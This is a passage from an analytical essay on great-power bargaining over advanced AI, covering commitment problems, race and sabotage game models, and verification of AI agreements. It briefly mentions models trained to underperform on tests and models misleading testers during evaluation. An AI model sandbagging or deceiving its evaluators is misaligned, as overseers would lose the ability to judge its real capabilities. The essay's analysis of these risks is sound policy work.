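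Some direct measurement now also comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

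Even a doubling, which is far short of an intelligence explosion, can change the result of the bargaining model. In the earlier example with very patient states, the deal held when A's rise took 50 periods. If the same rise takes 25 periods, the deal fails because the largest discounted growth in what A could lock in is 24.0, which exceeds the surplus of 20.

That calculation assumes that faster research at one company means a faster shift in power between countries, which is uncertain. If Chinese developers speed up just as much, p may not change. But a lead that stays the same in months represents more progress when everyone moves faster. At twice the pace, the six to seven month gap that ChinaTalk estimates would represent what used to be more than a year of progress. METR's evidence comes from a single American company, so it can't show which of these effects is larger. Its most informative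 part is also redacted, so a rival government has to guess at what it contains.

Better models also take time to become military or economic power. Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb it. AGI may well arrive sooner if AI keeps improving at the pace METR found. The second assumption is more robust because absorbing AGI depends more on procurement and training than on research, although an AI good enough to run factories would speed that up too.

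### What leaders believe, and whether haste helps

Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they expect a rival's AI to do. Rendall and colleagues use this point against Fearon, arguing that even if AI could never make a first strike succeed, a government that feared one might be quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

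Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for it. He doubts that Washington could manage this, because AI companies are heard far more than the government on AGI and need to excite investors. He also warns against assuming that Beijing sees the contest in the same way. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they can and make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A Chinese government that thought like this would see little reason to attack American laboratories, because it would be hoping to use their discoveries.

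Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who also contributed chapters to the collection, disagree about whether rapid progress makes such misjudgments worse. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess what its rival has and tends to assume the worst. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still very unsure of each other. She argues that a faster transition would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, and that AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their moves.

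Brundage thinks the haste itself is the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Developers who once held models back for months of testing were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. He expects governments to feel similar pressure to automate their forces, which could lead to what he calls a flash war, in which automated systems escalate before any human understands what is happening. Cold War governments had years to develop hotlines and doctrines, but AI could change the strategic situation within months.

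Much of this dispute depends on how open a fast race would be. Kreps assumes that governments could track each other's progress through published test results, the size of computing facilities and companies' disclosures about their models. She admits that an open country might lose to a secretive rival. Anthropic's redactions suggest that fast progress gives developers more to hide, because descriptions of how AI speeds up research are valuable to competitors. Kreps also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. METR's figures fit Brundage's timetable better.

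Kreps's remedy would also fail to solve the commitment problem. Openness doesn't address a shift that both governments can foresee, and a faster race makes p rise more in each period. The case for openness is still good, but it can be made without arguing for a faster race.

### When a state would attack to prevent the shift

Burdette and Demelash bring these quantities together in a framework for judging the risk of preventive attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables from the version that RAND published:

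- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well the available methods of attack would work
- how much those methods would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, where conflict includes extreme demands that the rival would make once it was stronger

Most of these have counterparts in Fearon's condition for preventive war, but the last is partly new. The condition assumes that A will use its new strength to demand all it can get. A government that expected its rival to show restraint would accept a larger shift in power.

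On this account, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark warns that advisers who convince leaders that AI is as powerful as many developers expect may also give those leaders a reason to attack.

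Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely, but more likely as a way to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that a country that already has AGI knows the technology works and may be able to use it in the attack. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over a technology that might never be developed.

Delaney starts from the same theory but reaches a more worrying conclusion. When a state breaks a treaty, other states usually trade with it less and stop cooperating with its armed forces. That penalty is weak, but it is the main one. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore it, so its rivals would be relying on its goodwill for their independence. Delaney concludes that the rivals could have a strong self-interested case for attacking first, and thinks war over AI is more likely than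 before applying Fearon's theory.

These views are closer than they look. Delaney focuses mostly on the size of the shift and thinks superintelligence would probably give a decisive advantage. Burdette and Demelash also consider whether an attack would work and what losses it would bring, and both considerations weigh against attacking a nuclear power. If leaders came to share Delaney's estimate and also thought they could stop the rival without heavy losses, the framework would predict what Delaney fears. It isn't clear that any government currently holds both beliefs.

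Governments can influence some of these variables without an agreement. The RAND version of the study suggests dispersing and hardening data centers, so that an attack on a few would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry, as part of a strategy for avoiding disaster however the technology develops. Resilience makes an attack less tempting, but it also makes it harder to stop a country that breaks a deal.

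### Races that could ruin both sides

In Fearon's model, the worst that can happen to B is that A wins. If either country could lose control of its AI, B also has to fear that A will destroy them both by trying to win. Three papers analyze this situation and reach quite different conclusions about whether the shared danger would restrain anyone.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears being left behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to stop is unstable even if both would benefit. Katzke and Futerman start from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a race for it could provoke a great-power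 war, on top of the risk that humans lose control of the winning system. A state that cares above all about survival should therefore prefer joint restraint. They add that the race could also undermine liberal democracy.

Their result depends on each state ranking joint restraint above racing alone. A government that was confident it could control its AI, and thought its rival would not dare to attack, could accept the rest of their argument and still want to race.

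Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy gains a prize worth V. Otherwise each player suffers a loss of D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. The player therefore deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

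Suppose I is 1, D is 20 and the AI is safe with probability 0.85. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy once the prize is worth about 1.2, but it has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 4.7. Tan calls the range between these two figures the suicide region, where each player deploys while expecting to lose by it. If D rises to 100, the upper figure becomes 18.8 and the lower one doesn't change, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either player.

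The result depends entirely on Tan's assumption that a player who waits is certain the rival will deploy, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. In Tan's comparison with nuclear war, a player who doesn't strike first survives with a payoff of about zero, so the size of the catastrophe does deter. If waiting in the AI race could sometimes lead the rival to wait too, D would affect the decision again.

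Believing that it is more careful than its rival can give a player an additional reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AI is safe with probability 0.85 and its rival's with probability 0.80, that reason is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1. This cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the player will deploy for any prize, however small. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their haste in roughly this way. When each player considers itself the safer one, greater fear of catastrophe leads to more racing.

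Tan's remedies are to hold whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage and to share the prize between winner and loser. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 43% of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. The winner would have to hand over that share after winning, and B has no more reason to believe A's promise to do so than any other promise A makes about its future strength.

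In the May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that fears catastrophe enough will pause in its own interest. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the harm from losing control, C, on the same scale. A country that pauses slows down but may still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. As a simplified example, suppose that two countries are equal, that a country that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, that it beats a paused rival 80% of the time, and that a safe loser gets nothing.

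| Cost of losing control (C) | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | Both race |
| 4 | Pause | Race | Depends on trust |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | Both pause |

With these numbers, a joint pause becomes stable once C reaches 1.5, and a country will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches 7.5. The middle row is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Tan's result appears if a paused country has no chance of winning. The catastrophe then cancels out when a country compares pausing with racing against a racing rival, so no value of C is high enough to make it pause alone. A joint pause is still possible if each side expects the other to keep to it and C is at least about 2.3.

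The full model by Roussel and colleagues also includes the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible. When the winner's advantage is smaller, pausing becomes rational at a lower level of potential harm. Greater certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence encourages racing, because the leader grows more confident and the laggard more desperate. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense. If this is right, visible breakthroughs could make a moratorium harder to sustain unless they also raised the fear of losing control.

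So the models disagree mainly about how a rival would respond to restraint. For the present, Tan's assumption looks too strong. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves room for its plans to depend on what the United States does. Tan might reply that Tan's model describes the end of a race, when both sides are ready to deploy. Tan makes this distinction when discussing a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). In that model, the players choose before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation. The two governments might therefore be able to agree on limits now but not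 later, even if they still feared the outcome as much as before.

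## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A government that fears a rival's rise may be able to cripple the rival's AI projects without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to threaten each other with such sabotage and argue that the threats could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a nuclear attack on itself. Under MAIM, a state has little reason to seek dominance through AI because it can expect other states to disable its project before it succeeds.

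*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the possible attacks in order of severity: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. The clearest justification for them would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and his coauthors' term for AI systems carrying out AI research with full autonomy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives two reasons for singling it out: it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and it could produce an AI that its own developers cannot control. Even a state with no hope of winning the race would therefore have a reason to stop it.

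### What the threat does to the bargaining range

In the first section's example, A had a 0.6 chance of prevailing, each side would lose 0.1 if the talks failed, and both sides preferred any deal that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the stake to no deal. Suppose B now threatens to sabotage A's program if the talks fail. The attack would cut A's chance to 0.4, and each side would lose another 0.1, A through the damage and B through retaliation and the risk of escalation. The table shows how the range of acceptable deals moves as both sides come to think the attack more likely.

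| Chance that B carries out the threat | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If A fully believes B's threat and the two sides settle at the midpoint, the threat gains B a fifth of the stake. But B will carry it out only if sabotage leaves B better off than doing nothing. B gains 0.2 if an attack succeeds and loses 0.1 whether or not it does, so B is worse off attacking if the chance of success is below one half. In that case A can work this out and will ignore the threat.

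Fear of the technology makes the threat more believable. If B also thinks that A's project carries a 15% chance of a disaster in which B would lose the whole stake, a successful attack is worth 0.35 to B, and B gains by attacking whenever the chance of success is above about 29%.

By the same arithmetic, A has a reason to evade the threat. It would give up as much as a fifth of the stake to put its project out of B's reach by hiding it, hardening it or finishing it quickly. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, raised the last possibility in March 2025, arguing that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. If so, B's threat loses value as A advances, and B has to carry it out or trade it away while it still works.

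They also argued that a state gains little by giving in, since halting its program is about as bad for it as losing the program to sabotage. This is correct if B demands a complete halt and offers nothing in return. In the example, A will refuse any deal worth less than 0.2, even if it is certain that B will attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by tying the threat to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, so that a state that avoids those methods keeps the rest of its program. B therefore needs to combine its threat with an offer and some assurance that it will not attack anyway after A complies.

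### Whether states could carry it out

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government can see nuclear missiles coming, knows who launched them and can be nearly certain that its retaliation will get through. They doubt that any of this holds for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is unfair because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state disrupts a rival's project when the project looks threatening, without waiting for an attack, and they argue that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

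The threat can work only if B knows what A is doing. Debs and Monteiro's model implies that a threat of attack cannot reliably deter an investment that B may not notice. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could hide some projects underground or spread them over many sites, and that a rival might misjudge even a visible one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause premature attacks, but attribute this danger to the race rather than to MAIM. That is only partly convincing, because a government that has promised to attack dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on doubtful evidence than one that has made no such promise. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the RAND critics' warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

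B also needs a line that A can recognize. Since AI improves in small steps, A can keep advancing without ever taking a step that seems worth a crisis. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. The term "recursion" is more specific than "AGI", but AI already does a growing share of AI research, and no obvious event separates heavy assistance from full autonomy. Estimates of how long a recursion would last also differ. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could be over in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it would take months to years in most projections.

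They add that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, and the uncertainty would be about how Washington would respond. With a recursion, B may not know whether anything has happened. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes the opposite risk, that a rival can safely go right up to an exact line.

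The dispute over whether states have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects is partly about what counts as success. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that large data centers are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that most labs have weak security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr seems right about destroying an entire industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja seem right about delaying one project. Delay has some value because a deal that fails when A rises quickly may hold when A rises slowly. But B might have to attack repeatedly to keep A's rise slow, and each attack would bring a new risk of escalation.

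Finally, B has to be willing to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the rival can deter sabotage too. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open the option of a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most people still regard training a model as legitimate and bombing a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. Until it does, threats of covert interference are more believable than threats of missile strikes.

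### From sabotage to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that the threat of sabotage could enforce limits on AI. No court can hold the United States or China to a limit, and wary rivals are unlikely to accept one unless they can detect violations and stop them. If each can disable the other's forbidden projects, neither has to rely on the other's promise. The threat would also put pressure on governments to agree to inspections, which they otherwise have little reason to rush into.

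This would help solve the commitment problem, as long as B can still sabotage A. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such a balance is stable only while projects are easy to see and disrupt. Security would have to be good enough to keep advanced models away from terrorists, but poor enough for rival governments to get in. A developer would probably find that level hard to aim for and even harder to maintain as AI improves both attack and defense. If projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

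Attribution matters more here than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. Anonymous sabotage may discourage A from building something, but B cannot win concessions by promising to stop unless A can tell whether B is keeping that promise. If a training run fails mysteriously a month after they sign an agreement, A has to decide whether its engineers made a mistake or B cheated. An agreement that replaces sabotage with inspections would need a way to investigate such failures. Barnett and Scher ask whether credible pledges of non-aggression, or a share in the benefits of AI, could help states move from mutual threats to a verified agreement. They rate the risk of war under mutual threats as high, even though they expect such threats to slow AI development.

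### Mutual sabotage as a game

Root models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which both countries choose sabotage although both would grow faster if they cooperated. The middle column below illustrates this game with invented payoffs, where a higher number means more growth. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If its rival sabotages, it gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back.

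| What the two countries do | No shared danger | Each expects to lose 2 unless both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One sabotages, the other holds back | 4 for the saboteur, 0 for the other | 2 for the saboteur, −2 for the other |
| Both sabotage | 1 each | −1 each |

Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because, in the textbook version, the threat of punishment tomorrow can deter players from cheating today and so sustain cooperation. A likely explanation is that a winner with a decisive weapon need not fear punishment, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

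In the last version, Root includes the accumulating risks that could make cooperation possible, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to other actors. The right-hand column gives an example, in which a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 from sabotage. Mutual sabotage remains stable, since a country that holds back alone gets −2. The game is now the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

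The illustration assumes that sabotage leaves the shared danger in place. But a government that expected a rival's project to escape control might see sabotage as the quickest way to make everyone safer, and greater fear would then lead to more sabotage. The danger encourages cooperation only if both governments believe that an agreement would reduce it more than disabling the other side's machines would.

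Root's one-shot game also leaves out bargaining. If the two countries in the illustration sabotage each other when they have no deal, each forgoes 2 by failing to agree. As in Fearon's puzzle, both would be better off with a deal, and here the commitment problem is the obstacle.

### Ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the defenses against such attacks into three strategies. The first, which he calls "protect and preempt", is to make an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can intercept attacks, conceal its facilities, harden them or build spares. It can also strike first at the rival's means of attack, but this risks starting the war it hopes to avoid. A state has to spend money and give up efficiency on protection in advance, and an attacker can target whichever point the defender has neglected. Some forms of sabotage are so cheap that a rival may try them even with a tiny chance of success.

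In the example, if A's defenses bring B's chance of success below one half, the threat no longer works and the range returns to 0.5–0.7. A then has less reason to negotiate and will ask for more when it does. Hendrycks and Khoja consider hardening a possible sign of belligerence, whereas Mueller ranks most protective measures among the least threatening to a rival. Even if A builds a bunker around a data center only for protection, B could find it alarming because it may remove B's last means of stopping a shift in power.

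Mueller's second strategy, "threaten and respond", is to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. If retaliation would raise B's cost of sabotage above 0.2, B loses by attacking even when success is certain. Threatening to damage B's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own program to stop the leader's. A harsher threat is harder to believe, especially if B thinks it can stay anonymous. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could combine the threat of massive retaliation with hardening and secrecy, which they call risky but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated MAIM. If the threat deters B, A is protected from having to concede. If it fails, both sides lose more when talks collapse, which widens the range of deals they prefer to a breakdown but makes a breakdown much more dangerous.

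The third strategy is to "reassure and reward" B, so that it prefers living with A's rise to attacking. Mueller's examples include joint AI development, openness about intentions and deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. This strategy helps negotiation the most because it improves the deal instead of changing what happens without one. It also conflicts with the other strategies, since a state cannot be both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and shared technology may help the rival attack.

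Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while each keeps up in the race and makes its society more resilient. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to solve the problem alone. His proposal depends on his belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side ever faces sudden defeat. If progress is much faster, he would be asking B to promise not to sabotage A just when it feared A most.

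Frelinger and Mueller try to avoid depending on any such forecast. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

Resilience has two opposite effects on the incentive to negotiate. Being able to withstand a conflict makes failure less damaging, so there is less to gain from a deal. Being able to counter a rival's new forces reduces the shift in power that would make the deal break down. In Powell's condition for very patient states, halving the share of the stake that fighting destroys, from 10% to 5%, lowers the largest shift that a deal can survive from about 11 percentage points to about 5. In that case, resilience makes a deal easier to sustain only if it also cuts the expected shift by more than half. If it does less, the strategy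 may still be worthwhile as insurance, but it makes agreement harder to reach.

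## Hidden capabilities and the price of inspection

So far, A and B have agreed about A's chance of prevailing. In practice, each knows things about its own AI that the other doesn't, so their estimates of that chance may differ widely. Private information is Fearon's other explanation for failed bargains, and it can prevent a deal even if neither side expects power to shift.

Suppose A and B each think they would prevail with a chance of 0.7 if they reached no deal, and that having no deal would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Each then values the no-deal outcome at 0.6 of the stake. A wants at least that much, but B will let A have at most 0.4, so no division satisfies both. At least one of them must be wrong, since their chances can't add up to more than 1, but each may think the other is mistaken.

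If A puts its own chance at p_A and B puts A's chance at p_B, a bargaining range exists only if

p_A − p_B < c_A + c_B.

In the example, A estimates its chance at 0.7, while B estimates A's chance at 0.3. The 0.4 difference is twice the combined loss from failure. Greater fear of a race could restore a range of deals that both would accept. If each side also expected to lose 0.15 from a shared disaster, as in the earlier example, the combined loss would be 0.5, and both would prefer any deal that gave A between 0.45 and 0.55 to no deal.

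The American and Chinese governments may well hold conflicting beliefs of this kind. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Washington expects its lead to last and Beijing expects to catch up, each will think it can hold out.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

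Each side has reasons to mislead the other, which undermines the obvious remedy of showing each other what they have. If A could raise B's estimate of A's chance by 0.1, B would be willing to concede up to 0.1 more. B knows this, so it will discount what A says about its strength, even the parts that are true. AI companies' need to excite investors adds to the problem.

A state may also want to look weaker than it is. A project that seems close to success may provoke sabotage, and competitors can copy a model on public display. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Whoever is right, an American developer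 now has a reason to show less of its best work. A Chinese firm with a strong model has to worry that Washington will treat it as stolen and tighten the controls on chips.

Public releases are also becoming a poorer guide to each country's AI capabilities. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials use export controls to decide which models developers may release, and that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed. A government can also lose some capabilities by demonstrating them. If A proved that its AI could break into B's power grid, B's engineers would fix the flaw.

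Test scores may understate what a developer's models can do, because the developer can submit a model that is not its best or train one to do badly. The model itself may also mislead the testers. Official Chinese guidance now names this danger, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial solution. A protected area on a chip would run only code both sides have approved and keep the model's contents secret from the tester. It could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined state, and researchers still know little about how to test for the properties that matter most. Even a perfectly accurate score would describe only the model. A's chance of prevailing,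 p, also depends on how many copies it can run and how well its companies and armed forces use them, so two governments could agree on every score and still disagree about p.

Fearon's model assumes that each side knows its own strength, which may not hold here. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no federal law requires American developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities. The main US testing center has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Beijing has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the necessary technical skill. Even an honest government could therefore misstate its own position, and it would have to learn more about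 its own laboratories before it could prove anything to a rival.

### How long cheating can go unnoticed

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It matters to bargaining because it limits what a party can gain by cheating before the other finds out. The time between a violation and its discovery is called the detection lag.

Suppose a deal is worth v a month to A, compared with having no deal. Cheating brings A an extra g a month until B discovers it after T months. B then ends the deal, and A loses v in every later month. If A values next month's benefits at δ times this month's, the gain from cheating is worth g(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) today and the loss is worth vδ^T/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal therefore pays when

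g(1 − δ^T) ≤ vδ^T.

The table gives the longest detection lag at which A still does better by keeping the deal.

| Monthly gain from cheating (g) | Longest lag if δ is 0.98 | Longest lag if δ is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of v | 54 months | 10 months |
| Equal to v | 34 months | 6.6 months |
| Four times v | 11 months | 2.1 months |
| Ten times v | 4.7 months | 0.9 months |

A monthly δ of 0.98 means that A values a benefit a year away at 78% of the same benefit today. At 0.90, the figure is only 28%. A leader who expects to lose office soon or doubts that the deal will last might discount the future this heavily, and would need much closer watching.

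Inspections can deter A even if they are unlikely to find the violation in any given month. If g equals v and the chance of finding it is the same every month, a monthly chance of about 2% is enough when δ is 0.98, but it has to be about 11% when δ is 0.90.

All of this assumes that B can still punish A after T months. Suppose A gains a decisive strategic advantage before B finds out, and can then take more each month than it got under the deal. A gains g a month while cheating and is still better off afterward, so it does better by cheating at every value of δ. Patience made the deal easier to keep in the table, but it doesn't help here because A faces no later loss.

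A six-month delay in detecting a secret project would be about as long as the lead ChinaTalk estimates for the United States. If both countries agreed to stop training new models but one secretly continued at its old pace, it could advance in those six months by as much as the gap that now separates them. A secret project would have fewer chips and would probably move more slowly, so the other country might have somewhat longer to find it.

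A fast violation need not defeat a deal, however. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) show that an agreement can work even when cheating is very tempting, if monitoring is good enough. If B can see immediately that A has started to cheat, it can respond just as it would have without a deal. B then loses nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of racing in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a total ban, because a little cheating changes the balance less when both sides already have many weapons. By the same reasoning, an agreement to slow AI development might require less intrusive inspection than an agreement to halt it.

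### What inspectors learn besides compliance

States rarely agree to better monitoring, which is strange if it can support almost any deal. Coe and Vaynman argue that the obstacle is the other information monitoring reveals. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A deal that depends on inspections therefore has to let B see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that B would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements.

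In the sabotage example from the previous section, B gains from an attack only if its chance of success is above one half. Suppose A's secrecy keeps that chance at 0.4, and inspectors learn enough about A's data centers to raise it to 0.6. B's threat then becomes believable. If talks later fail, A can expect 0.28 instead of 0.5, and the bargaining range moves from 0.50–0.70 to 0.28–0.68. Its midpoint falls from 0.60 to 0.48, so by admitting the inspectors A could lose 12% of the stake the next time the two sides bargain. Expelling them would not reverse the loss, because they would keep what they had learned.

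Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three different rivalries. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies were used to Iraqi concealment and concluded in 2002, with little direct evidence, that the programs were continuing. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The powers did limit large warships, which they could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

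These cases make the mechanism credible, especially Iraq's, because the country was hiding so little. They are weaker evidence of how often the trade-off determines the outcome, although the three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

The burden of inspection also varies between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be lighter where a free press already reports on the government and civilian firms own the sites. By that standard, identical inspections would burden China more than the United States, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show that American companies have secrets too. The planned channel for reporting AI incidents raises the same problem on a small scale, since a report that an AI agent has broken into a network also reveals what the agent can do. Triolo told VOA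 that the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect such information.

A country's politics can change the balance between these considerations. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can sometimes make arms control possible between adversaries.

### The arms control "dead zone"

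How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapon technologies on two measures. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which depends on factors such as physical appearance and how quickly an owner could convert one to the other. The second is how widely the economy and the armed forces use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

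| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft: deals that need little intrusive inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, at a tolerable risk | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI there and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's conventional forces, but checking a general-purpose AI model might require access to its algorithms, training data and the owner's plans for it.

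Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognize while leaving AI itself alone. The leading states and companies would form a cartel that requires military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinctive chips or stay on separate networks. Members would refuse to share military AI with outsiders who did not follow the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because governments are valuable customers and exclusion is expensive. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

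This could help with weapons, but it would do less for the bargain over frontier AI. A watermark identifies only the systems of states that comply, since a cheating state could leave it off. B may also be more afraid of a civilian model that speeds up research than of anything with a military label. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if a secret advantage stayed small and brief, and if the first country to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage. They also assume that commercial pressure will keep breakthroughs public, an assumption that looks less safe now that both governments are restricting releases. Their proposal is therefore suited to a modest shift in power, which would make a deal easier to reach anyway.

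### What inspectors could check, and how soon

The case for a dead zone is strongest for software, but training a large model also takes chips, which inspectors can count. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories require. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks such choke points, since firms like DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite export controls. But counting a rival's chips is easier than keeping the rival from getting them, and a count may be enough for an agreement.

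Scher and Thiergart reviewed the methods available for checking chips and training runs:

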